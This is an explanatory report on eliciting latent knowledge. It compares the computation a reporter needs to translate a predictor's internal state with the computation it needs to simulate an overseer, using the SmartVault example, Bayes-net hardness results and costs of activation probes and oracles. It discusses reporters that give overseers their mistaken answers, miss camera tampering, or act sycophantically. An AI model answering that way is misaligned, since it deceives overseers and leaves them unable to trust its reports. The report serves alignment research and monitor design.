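# The cost of simulating an overseer compared with the cost of translating a predictor's internal state

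## Two ways an AI system can answer an overseer's questions

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory. The obvious approach is to train the system on questions people can answer and hope that it also answers truthfully on questions they can't.

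Two different procedures are consistent with training on human-written answers. The system can find the answer in its own picture of the situation and put it into human terms, or it can work out what the people who wrote the training answers would say. The procedures agree when those people are right but differ when they would be fooled, which is when a truthful answer is most valuable. If training tends to settle on whichever of two equally accurate procedures needs less computation, then which one the system learns depends largely on how much computation each takes.

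### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use the invented example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond and has a camera and many actuators. People don't know how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the first stretch of camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure goes through many action sequences, a second model estimates how people would rate each forecast, and the system carries out the sequence with the best estimated rating.

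The rating depends on how the forecast footage looks. That footage can be the same for an action sequence that keeps the thief out and one that lets the thief leave with the diamond while the camera replays an old picture. A search wide enough to find clever ways of protecting the diamond may also find clever ways of making it look protected, and the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too.

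Still, to predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its *internal state*, the intermediate quantities it computes. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads the internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still there?" An *overseer*, a person with or without AI help, supplies the answers for training. In the training episodes, a weak AI is at the controls, so the overseer can always tell what happened. Some episodes include tampering, but it is clumsy enough that the overseer always spots it.

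### Bayes nets and inference

How a reporter can use a predictor's internal state depends on how the predictor works. As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a *Bayes net*, a model of the world as variables linked by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it.

Suppose the overseer's net has three variables: whether the diamond is in the vault (D), whether someone has tampered with the camera (T), and whether the footage shows a diamond (V). Arrows run from D to V and from T to V. The overseer puts the chance that the diamond is there at 90% and the chance of tampering at 1%, and treats the two as independent. An honest camera shows whatever is there; a tampered one shows a diamond regardless. The probability of any full combination is then a product, with one factor for each variable:

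P(D, T, V) = P(D) × P(T) × P(V | D, T)

*Inference* means working out the probable values of unobserved variables from observed ones, here D and T from V. Before the overseer sees any footage there are four possibilities:

| Diamond | Camera | Probability | Footage shows a diamond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Honest | 89.1% | Yes |
| Present | Tampered | 0.9% | Yes |
| Gone | Honest | 9.9% | No |
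| Gone | Tampered | 0.1% | Yes |

Footage of a diamond rules out only the third row. The remaining rows add up to 90.1%, and the diamond is present in 90.0 of those 90.1 points, so the overseer should now be 99.9% sure that it is there. The probability the overseer assigns to tampering rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.1%.

With so few variables, the arithmetic is easy. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Shortcuts exist for nets with a simple enough structure, but a rich model of the world contains problems that nobody can solve exactly. Those problems require *best-effort inference*, whose accuracy depends on how much computation it uses.

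The predictor's net may look nothing like the overseer's. In one illustration from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space, but none for "the diamond is in the vault".

### The two reporters at work

A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers by mapping the predictor's internal state into the overseer's concepts. A *human simulator* answers by working out what the overseer would conclude from the observations. Giving the overseer AI help may change the net the simulator reasons in, but its procedure stays the same.

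In the first case, a thief breaks in, the actuators stop him, and the forecast footage accurately shows the diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator checks the points in space inside the vault, finds the diamond at one of them, sets the overseer's variable D to "present", and answers yes. The human simulator takes only the footage, the action sequence and the forecast from the internal state. It runs the overseer's inference on them, gets a 99.9% probability that the diamond is present, and also answers yes.

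If the action sequence instead corrupts the camera's memory so that it replays an old picture while the thief walks out with the diamond, the forecast footage is the same as before. The direct translator goes through the same points, finds no diamond at any of them, sets D to "gone", and answers no. It can do this without an explanation of how the camera failed. The human simulator has the full action sequence, including the steps that corrupt the memory, but those steps have no significance in the overseer's net. The same arithmetic gives 99.9% again, so the human simulator answers yes.

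*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post on the problem, argues that the reporters differ in structure rather than motive. A human simulator reasons its own way to an answer, much as a person would, and uses little from the predictor beyond the forecast. The name "human simulator" can suggest a system that tries to please its audience, but the post argues that this is a misreading.

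Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since given sharper definitions of what each reporter answers. In their framework an answer about a variable Y is honest if it is the most probable value of Y under the system's own model, given what the system observes:

honest answer = the y that maximises P_system(Y = y | what the system observes)

An "evaluation simulator", their term for the human simulator, gives the overseer's best guess instead:

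simulated answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the overseer observes)

These definitions distinguish the two kinds of answer, for automated overseers as well as people, but they don't describe how a reporter reaches its answer. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model has the same variables as the world it describes, and that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. Under those assumptions, there is nothing to translate and the amount of computation doesn't matter. Comparing how much computation the two procedures need therefore still requires the 2021 account of them.

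### Why accuracy cannot choose between them

The overseer is always right in the training episodes, so the reporter that says what the overseer would say and the reporter that says what is true give the same answers. This includes the episodes with clumsy tampering, where both answer that the diamond is gone. Both match every training answer, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They would still have the same loss after more episodes of the same kind.

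Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it, and the training procedure does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training. Then the procedure may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. It also no longer applies if the procedure selects a reporter on grounds other than its answers, such as how much computation it uses.

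Mistakes by the overseer break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator in the simulator's favour. If the overseer misses a well-hidden theft and labels the stolen item "still there", the simulator reproduces the label, while training penalises the translator for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any systematic error lets the simulator reach a lower loss.

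Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the system's best guess about the overseer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if an overseer makes learnable mistakes in training, every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator. Only systematic mistakes have this effect, because neither reporter can predict random ones. With perfect labels, a fully capable system could be an evaluation simulator but doesn't have to be.

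Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found the same difference in experiments where a strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker one. They made one set of labels with a supervisor that used only some of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. They made another by flipping correct labels at random until both sets were equally accurate. Students trained on the reproducible mistakes did little better than their supervisor, and agreed with it more often than the supervisor was right. Students trained on the random mistakes became substantially more accurate than their labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the weak label into the prompt, which made imitation trivial. On average, the students closed 0.2% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a student trained on true answers, compared with about 20% on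 the original tasks.

These classification tasks were very different from training a reporter attached to a predictor, but they bear on which kind of error to worry about. An overseer who says "still there" whenever the footage shows a diamond is making a very predictable mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites sycophancy in language models as a present-day example of a simple but undesirable rule that greatly lowers the loss because the feedback is flawed.

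Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set labelling errors aside. They argue that if training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small enough number of errors. To make errors rarer, they suggest penalising only answers that the overseer is confident are wrong, having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken, and having people recheck the few labels with the most influence on the result. Making errors rare enough may still be difficult. Collecting a billion examples without a mistake takes an error rate of about one in a billion, whereas a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any rate well below one in 10,000. If the direct translator has an advantage because it uses fewer resources, that advantage must be large enough to outweigh the remaining errors.

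### Description length and computation cost

A reporter can be "cheaper" in two senses. Its *description length* is the amount of information needed to specify it. Its *computation cost* is the number of operations it performs to answer one question, beyond those the predictor has already done.

A short program can run for a very long time. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells with three rules: a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The program fits on a page, but running it for a million steps on a thousand-by-thousand grid takes a trillion cell updates. A table of the populations of a million towns is the opposite, since it has a million entries but takes only one lookup to use.

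Favouring short reporters in training may therefore select a different reporter than favouring fast ones. Christiano and colleagues consider both preferences and find the one for speed more promising, because of the last clause in the definition of computation cost. The predictor already has to do its own inference to forecast the footage, and the direct translator can reuse the results without repeating that inference, while the human simulator has to carry out a second inference in the overseer's net.

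### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a case in which that training would produce a bad reporter, specifying how the predictor works internally and how the overseer answers questions. The builder can ask for more detail or argue that the case is inconsistent. If the case is consistent, the proposal fails, even if the case is improbable.

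This is why Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets. They expect real models to reason in a much messier way, and claim only that a predictor could work like this, so a sound training method would have to cope with it. They also limit the breaker to clear failures, in which the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model must in some recognisable sense have the correct information. They hold training methods to such a strict standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

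Under this standard, a single coherent case in which simulation is easier than translation defeats a proposal that relies only on translation being easier, no matter how many cases support the proposal. Such a counterexample is not evidence that real systems will go wrong.

The finished system must also run in about the same time as the original predictor, take a similar amount of computation to train, and forecast about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution because they expect strong incentives to build the unsafe version if it works better. They do not define "about the same" exactly, though they would like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the computation the original system uses. The limit on running time applies to honest reporters too, so a direct translator that took a hundred times as long as the predictor to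 establish whether the diamond was there would fail the requirement even though it gave the right answer.

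## How the two costs grow with the overseer and the predictor

Let T(P) be the cost of translating from a predictor of size P, and let S(O) be the cost of simulating an overseer who uses an amount of computation O to reach an answer. Both are amounts of computation per question. P can be the number of variables in the predictor's Bayes net. O covers all the reasoning behind the overseer's answer, including that of any AI assistants.

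S(O) and T(P) are the minimum costs for a reporter that simulates the overseer and one that translates the predictor's internal state. T(P) therefore excludes waste, such as going through the internal state ten times when once would do. S(O) doesn't have to equal O, because the argument requires only that S tends to rise with O. S(O) is lower than O if the simulator finds a shortcut to the overseer's verdict, and higher if it has to reconstruct something the overseer knew from the start.

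T(P) also makes sense only if a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues say they have no general specification of one. They picture it as a correspondence from the predictor's variables to the real world, joined to one from the real world to the overseer's variables. In the cases they work with, such as the location of a diamond, the correct translation is clear.

### A fixed overseer and a growing predictor

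At first sight translation looks cheaper, since the simulator has to run inference through the overseer's whole net to answer even one simple question. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training with a *time penalty*, a term in the training loss that makes reporters pay for the computation they use:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × computation used

The number λ sets how heavily computation is penalised. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same error, so the one that uses less computation has the lower total of error and penalty. This is the translator when T(P) is less than S(O), and the simulator when T(P) is greater.

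The problem arises when the predictor grows and the overseer O stays the same. Even if the predictor has a thousand times as many variables, the simulator still receives the same footage, actions and forecast, so the simulation cost S(O) is constant.

The translator works on the predictor's own variables, and a larger predictor has more of them. Suppose the vault has a volume of 100 cubic metres. The predictor that has a variable for what occupies each point in space needs 100 million variables for the vault if the points are one centimetre apart, and 100 billion if they are one millimetre apart. A translator that goes through them all then does a thousand times as much work to establish that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 nodes, or variables. They suggest that at that size almost any question might require looking at a great many nodes, and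 that the total work would be large even if the work on each node were trivial.

Simulation costs less than translation once T exceeds S(O), even if T later stops rising. This matters because in the most natural accounts of rising translation costs, the rise does eventually stop. Christiano and colleagues give one such account when they discuss description length. They imagine a predictor that describes a room in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, with a longer route back to "how many people are in the room?" at each stage. They call the example unrealistic and note that the physical world has only finite complexity, though they suspect that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

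How fast T rises matters too. If the predictor kept something like an index of where objects are, T might be proportional to the logarithm of P. Translating the state of a predictor with 10^13 variables would then take about 43 steps, and one ten times larger would take three or four more. At that rate, T might stay below S(O) for any predictor that anyone could build. The fixed-overseer argument therefore needs a case in which T rises steeply, and Christiano and colleagues try to supply one in an appendix.

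### The Game of Life calculation

The appendix describes a world that consists entirely of Conway's Game of Life. The people in it observe only the total number of live cells in 1000-by-1000 grids.

The predictor has learned the real rules. It holds possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. When observations come in, it discards the histories that contradict them, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and forecasts future counts from the remaining histories.

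The people think in terms of objects. Their list includes a kind of size 5 that moves diagonally and a kind of size 13 that moves along a row or column at twice the speed. They class anything they can't identify as "active" or "stable", and use the rule of thumb that active things turn stable in 10% of steps. Like the predictor, they do inference by discarding histories that don't fit, but their histories are of objects instead of cells.

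Every question in the appendix's cost analysis is about the probability that a certain kind of object is at a certain place at a certain time. Each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. The translator looks up the pattern, checks each of the predictor's remaining histories for it at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that match. If three histories remain, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first and last match, the answer is 70%. The simulator instead takes from each history the counts people would observe, works out what they would infer from those counts, and reports the probability they would give to the object being there.

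Translation takes more computation as patterns get larger. Christiano and colleagues treat looking up a pattern as taking almost no computation, but comparing a pattern of n cells with the grid takes n comparisons. For the simulator, the step that takes the most computation is deciding whether a history of objects is compatible with the observed counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become correspondingly coarser as objects span more cells, so the computation for this step grows more slowly than n. Simulation can then take less computation than translation once patterns are large enough.

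They don't give growth rates for the simulator beyond "sublinear", so the following figures are invented. Suppose translation takes n operations and simulation takes 1000 times the square root of n:

| Cells in the pattern (n) | Translation: n | Simulation: 1000 × √n | Cheaper method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Translation, by a factor of 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
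| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Simulation, by a factor of 10 |

The simulator costs much more than the translator when n is small but eventually costs less, because its cost rises only tenfold each time n rises a hundredfold. Making the translator more efficient by a constant factor only moves the crossing to a larger n. If it needed just one comparison for every thousand cells, translation would cost n/1000, and the two costs would meet at a trillion cells instead of a million. Only a translator whose cost grew no faster than the simulator's would avoid the crossing.

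This argument depends heavily on the assumption that observations become coarser. That is reasonable for people who track objects thousands of cells wide, since they don't need a separate count for every few cells. But if they kept making fine-grained observations, the number of counts to explain would grow with the patterns, and the cost of explaining them could grow as fast as the cost of translation.

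A second assumption is that the simulator needs little computation to get its observations. Counting the live cells in a 1000-by-1000 grid means reading a million cells, but Christiano and colleagues treat this as a small computation because people design observations for their own use. A better justification is that the predictor already has to produce the counts to compare its histories with the data and make its forecast, so the simulator can reuse them without extra computation. However, the translator can likewise reuse anything else the predictor has computed, and the linear cost in the appendix rests on the assumption that none of it helps.

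### Whether every cell needs checking

Christiano and colleagues assert that the translator must match every cell in the pattern. For one kind of question this is plainly right. If "the object is there" means that all n cells have exactly the right values, a translator that leaves one cell unread can't be sure of a yes, since that cell could be wrong. (A no can be much cheaper, because one wrong cell settles it.)

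But the overseer's concepts are rarely so exact. A diamond with a few atoms missing is still a diamond. Even in the Game of Life, objects can survive some damage. The block, a common stationary pattern, is a square of four live cells. If it loses one cell, the other three survive because each has two live neighbours, and the missing cell comes back to life one step later because it has three.

Where small differences don't matter, a translator can check a random sample of cells. Suppose that whenever the object is absent, at least 10% of the cells at that location differ from the pattern. A translator that checks 100 random cells has at most a 0.9^100 chance of missing every difference, or about one in 38,000. 100 checks work equally well whether the pattern has ten thousand cells or ten billion.

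The same thing happens in the vault. If the diamond is a roughly round stone two centimetres across, a translator that tests points one centimetre apart can't miss it. That takes 100 million tests, whether the predictor's own variables are a millimetre apart or a micrometre apart. The computation needed depends on the size of the diamond and of the vault, and stops rising with P.

A breaker could respond by choosing a concept for which samples are useless. Suppose an object counts as present when the number of live cells in a region is even. Changing any one cell changes the answer, so the translator would have to read them all. But a predictor whose forecast depends on this fact has to compute it too, and the answer is then probably stored in one place in its internal state, where the translator can read it.

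The hardest case for the translator is a predictor that uses a fact without ever computing it explicitly. For example, a physics simulation could update each point from its neighbours and trace the light from each point to the camera. The footage would depend on the diamond through millions of local steps, but no single step would establish that the diamond is there. The translator would have to work that out itself, and whether it could still do so from samples depends on how closely tampering can resemble a real diamond at the sampled points.

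So translation costs can grow in proportion to P, but nothing in the Game of Life example requires it. Christiano and colleagues say only that the translator may need more computation. That would be enough for a worst-case argument if the case were fully specified, with a concept that needs every cell and a simulator that doesn't. The appendix partly specifies the case, since its cost comparison depends on assumptions about both costs.

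### Best-effort inference and what the predictor has already worked out

So far this report has treated the simulator's cost as constant, or nearly so. Christiano and colleagues say that if it were constant, the predictor's growth would be enough to defeat the time penalty. But the simulator does best-effort inference, so they think its cost depends on how accurate it has to be.

They describe a training set in which this matters. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and plans around number 9. An observer who looks at the footage and the actions happens to consider numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well.

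A simulator that copies this observer will give the wrong answer. One that goes through all 100 weaknesses will find number 9 and match the operator's label, but it has to consider about 33 times as many possibilities as the observer did. If the operator combines two weaknesses, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with three there are 161,700 possible sets. The operator chose the plan, so they didn't have to search for it when labelling. S(O) can therefore be much larger than O when the overseer has inside knowledge of what happened.

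If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the operator's attack, it has probably already found the weakness that the attack exploits. The direct translator then only has to read off that result, rather than search for the weakness itself.

In another invented example, a predictor spends 10^12 operations working out what is going on in the vault, and a translator needs 10^9 operations to turn the result into an answer. If the simulator needs another 10^12 operations to find an equally good explanation in the overseer's net, translation takes a thousandth as many operations as simulation. If the same question needs only 10^6 operations of inference in the overseer's net, simulation takes a thousandth as many as translation. The predictor's size, P, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself determine which method needs fewer operations.

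Christiano and colleagues suggest that the translator may save more computation as AI systems get bigger, which would give it a lasting advantage. This requires the inference problems to get harder too. If the problems in training stay easy, the simulator soon stops benefiting from extra computation, and the amount it needs is effectively constant again.

A reporter that simulates the overseer could also look in the predictor's internal state for a hint about which weakness to check first, then run the overseer's inference from there. This would save a lot of searching. But to use the hint, the reporter has to know how the predictor represents weaknesses in camera software, which is already partial translation. Christiano and colleagues would count even that as progress, because researchers could try to extract the working translator from the reporter.

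A predictor that forecasts human behaviour might contain a model of how people think, and the simulator could reuse that model instead. Christiano and colleagues expect this reuse to be almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter learn together. It would make the simulator shorter to specify, but it would save running time only if the predictor had already run the overseer's reasoning about this particular footage. Forecasting what a camera in a vault will show doesn't normally require running that reasoning.

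### Why inference in a Bayes net is hard

How much the translator saves depends on how hard inference is. Running a Bayes net forwards is easy. One starts with the variables that no arrow points to and follows the arrows down, drawing a value for each variable from its probabilities. Inferring causes from an observation is much harder, because it means finding the explanation that fits. Christiano and colleagues use encryption as an extreme example. A person with the key can encrypt a message instantly, but recovering the message from the encrypted text alone is prohibitively difficult. Any net that models the whole world contains problems like this, because the world includes people who send encrypted messages.

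Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none of them has one.

A panel of switches illustrates why the result holds. A coin toss puts each of n switches up or down, and a lamp lights if every condition on a list is true. Each condition mentions three switches: for example, "switch 4 is up, or switch 9 is down, or switch 12 is up". This is a Bayes net, with arrows from the switches to the conditions and from the conditions to the lamp. The probability that the lamp lights is

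P(lamp on) = (number of settings that satisfy every condition) / 2^n

This probability is greater than zero only if at least one setting satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard. Anyone with a fast method of exact inference could solve 3-SAT quickly by computing the probability and checking whether it is zero.

Accepting approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and if only one of them works, the lamp lights about once in a million tries, which can be rounded to zero for most purposes. But the simulator must compute the probability of a cause given what the camera shows, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating this kind of probability is NP-hard too, even if the estimate can be off by almost 0.5 in either direction.

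The panel shows how such poor estimates could still solve 3-SAT. We first estimate the probability that switch 1 is up, given that the lamp is on. If switch 1 is up in every working setting, the true probability is 1 and the estimate must be above 0.5; if it is down in every working setting, the estimate must be below 0.5. If there are working settings of both kinds, either position will do. We therefore fix switch 1 in the position the estimate favours, then do the same for switch 2, and so on. After n estimates, the switches are in a working setting if one exists, and it is easy to check whether they are.

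Both theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every net and every observation, unless all the other problems in the same family also have fast methods. They don't show that any particular net is hard. The three-variable net for the diamond and the camera takes a few lines of arithmetic, and efficient exact methods exist for nets with at most one route between any two variables. A training set full of clumsy thefts may never require a difficult inference. The theorems also don't give a growth rate for S, so they can't establish that S(O) will remain larger than T(P).

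They also concern nets that get larger and larger, whereas a fixed overseer has one net of one size. Exact inference in that net takes a fixed amount of computation, but that amount could be enormous. Listing every combination of 44 yes-or-no variables takes about 1.8 × 10^13 rows, which is already more than the number of nodes in the predictor that Christiano and colleagues imagine, and 100 variables take about 10^30. If no shortcut is available, a simulator will never get close to using that much computation, because it will stop when the extra accuracy is no longer worth the extra computation. So the claim that S is constant for a fixed overseer can be true in the limit but a poor guide to any predictor that people might build.

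The same difficulty applies to the predictor, whose inference is also best-effort. A translator can report only the explanations that the predictor has found. For example, an encrypted message that neither the predictor nor the simulator can decrypt makes inference very hard but gives the translator no advantage.

### Savings in length and savings in running time

In the online discussion of the 2021 report, a reader suggested that if the translator can reuse the predictor's work, it should save on description length as well as computation. The reply was that both savings are real, but only the saving in computation can keep growing.

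The simulator's description has to include the overseer's model of the world and a procedure for doing inference in it. A translator that avoids both saves only their combined length, which is the same whether the predictor has a million variables or 10^13. But the translator's own description may get longer as the predictor grows. In the Game of Life appendix, the translator has to contain the full pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to n, while Christiano and colleagues expect the description of how objects behave to grow more slowly.

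The translator can save as much computation as the simulator would use for inference, and the length of the overseer's model doesn't limit that amount. Consider a net of 44 yes-or-no variables in which at most three arrows point to any variable. Each variable needs at most eight probabilities, so 352 numbers are enough to describe the whole net, but listing every combination of values takes about 1.8 × 10^13 rows. A 45th variable adds at most eight numbers to the description and doubles the number of rows. If the net is well structured, inference can be faster than listing every combination, but the description is short either way.

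This is a good reason to prefer a penalty on time to a penalty on length, but it shows only that the translator's advantage has no fixed upper limit, not that the advantage will grow. The translator saves a lot of time only if the simulator has to do a lot of inference to match the labels. The limit on how much the translator can save in description length can also rise. If AI assistants keep extending the overseer's understanding as the predictor grows, the overseer's model gets longer, so the translator can save more by leaving it out.

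### Costly in absolute terms or relative to the predictor

In the fixed-overseer argument, T(P) can grow without limit. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this makes the original problem impossible. If a solution has to work in the worst case, and the correct translation can then take an arbitrarily large amount of computation, no practical method can succeed. Demski concluded that researchers must either find a reason why translation can't take so much computation or settle for a less ambitious goal.

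Paul Christiano replied that the cost of translation can grow without limit in absolute terms while staying bounded relative to the predictor. If the reporter always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, for example, it would grow without limit as predictors did, but training the two together might be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone. Demski answered that he had meant cost relative to the predictor from the start, since the reporter receives the predictor's state as its input, so part of the disagreement came from the wording.

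Demski also considered what the predictor can be said to know. He pointed out that if a reporter had to report everything that follows from the predictor's state, its work would never end. For example, if the predictor knew how a row of dominoes was arranged, the reporter would need to know how they all fall. He compared knowledge that is too hard to access to a book in code whose owner can't use what it contains.

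Demski proposed a way to draw the line. Take a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and either reports a certain fact correctly or declines to answer. If the program has length K and running time t, the predictor knows the fact at level L when the program gives an answer and

K + log t < L

With logarithms to base 2, a program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. This definition excludes the book in code if breaking the code takes long enough. But the logarithm gives running time very little weight. A program that runs a thousand times longer scores only about 10 points more, so a fact can count as known at a modest level even when T(P) for that fact is far greater than S(O).

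Christiano preferred to define knowledge by use. On this definition the predictor knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on that fact and makes better forecasts as a result. There is then some hope that translation costs no more than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends only on the overseer's model:

T(P) ≤ (cost of the part of the predictor that uses the fact) + (an amount set by the overseer's model)

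He hoped this was true but gave no proof. The intuition is that the predictor had to get from its data to something that depends on the diamond, and a translator shouldn't need much more than that to get to the diamond itself.

A later critic gave two reasons to doubt this bound. First, the predictor may represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without combining them, so answering "is the diamond inside the vault?" takes an additional calculation, and other questions could take far longer ones. Second, once the predictor has forecast that a screen will stand in front of the camera, nothing behind the screen affects the footage, so by Christiano's definition the predictor might not know whether the diamond is still there, which is what the overseer wants to find out.

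Additional calculations are not much of a worry for the straightforward questions that Christiano and colleagues care about most, because comparing a position with a set of walls takes little computation. The screen is a more serious problem. Still, a predictor that forecasts the picture on the screen has to represent the screen, so a translator could report that the camera is no longer showing the vault. That may be enough for an overseer who is deciding whether to approve a plan.

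Even if Christiano's bound holds, the time penalty can still favour the simulator when the predictor grows and the overseer stays the same. Suppose translation always takes 0.1% of P and simulating the overseer takes a billion operations. The two take the same amount of computation when P is 10^12. When P reaches 10^13, translation takes ten billion operations, so the penalty favours the simulator by a factor of ten. The translator can still be practical to use, because it adds only 0.1% to the computation needed to run the system.

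The bound does provide a target for S(O). If T(P) is at most some fraction of P plus an amount that depends on the overseer's model, then making S(O) larger than that total would be enough to ensure that translation takes less computation than simulating the overseer. The smaller the fraction is in real models, the less computation the overseer would have to do. If T(P) could be arbitrarily large compared with P, no amount of computation by the overseer would guarantee this result.

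## What it costs to read the internal state of present models

A language model is a predictor of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, which make up the model's internal state. The model's size, P, is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers can copy the activations and count the operations a reader performs on them, so they can estimate T(P), at least for questions whose answers they already know.

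### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained to answer one question:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations for one token at one layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the answer is yes and low when it is no.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. A probe on one layer therefore does 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or roughly 16,000 operations. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total, which is about 8.5 million times as many. The probe thus uses about 0.00001% of the model's computation, far less than the 0.1% of the predictor's resources that the bounded reporter used in Christiano's example.

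The figure excludes the work of producing the activations, which the model does anyway. Copying them takes very little extra work. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no detectable delay when a 7-billion-parameter model processed one text at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight together. But running the 70-billion-parameter model again just to get the activations would eliminate almost the whole saving.

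### Probes compared with separate judges

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with language models at judging, on the same text, whether a conversation is "high-stakes", meaning that it could lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples, so it acted as the overseer. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The researchers either prompted or fine-tuned the six judge models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

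On six outside datasets, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes did about as well as the fine-tuned judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than the largest prompted judges. The gap was clearer at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best judge detected 55%. Adding some examples from the target datasets to the probes' training improved them a lot, and with enough examples they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge.

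Text judges were also more accurate in a newer comparison. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares four probes with two text judges at detecting harmful responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. The probes had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982, while the judges, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996. With thresholds intended to give 1% false alarms, the probe with the highest AUROC caught 89.6% of harmful responses but raised false alarms on 3.9% of safe ones. The 7-billion-parameter judge caught 92.8% and raised false alarms on only 0.2%. The result was less one-sided when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the response was still being written. One probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses in that setting, while the 7-billion-parameter judge caught 57.5% and raised more false alarms.

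*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes were more accurate than external models such as GPT-4o-mini in preliminary tests on harmful prompts. Across these experiments, a probe gets most of the accuracy of a separate judge with a tiny fraction of the computation.

These experiments mainly measure the value of reusing the model's work, rather than how translation compares with simulation. A separate judge works only from the text, as a human simulator works only from the observations, but S(O) is a minimum, and a simulator inside the model could reuse the model's activations too. McKenzie and colleagues suggest one way a judge could do this. Their 70-billion-parameter judge used its own prompt, so it had to process each conversation from the start. If the monitored model instead got the question at the end of the conversation it had just processed, it could reuse its earlier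 work. For a 1,000-token conversation and a 30-token question, that would cut the judge's computation by about 97%, although McKenzie and colleagues don't know how accurate the answers would be.

### Decoders that answer in ordinary language

A probe answers only the question it was trained on, so it is far less general than a reporter that can answer any question about the vault. Decoders that produce ordinary language come closer but take far more compute.

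In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5) to answer questions about the original models' activations. Each question to a fine-tuned copy, called an oracle, contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations at those positions after the oracle's second layer. The oracle then writes an answer as a language model normally would.

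Each token of the exchange takes as much computation as a token of the model's ordinary work. If the question, the placeholders and the answer take 60 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter oracle performs about 8.4 × 10^12 operations, or 500 million times as many as a probe on one token. That is 6% of the computation the model would use for a 1,000-token conversation, so asking one question is practical. Asking a hundred would take six times as much computation as the conversation.

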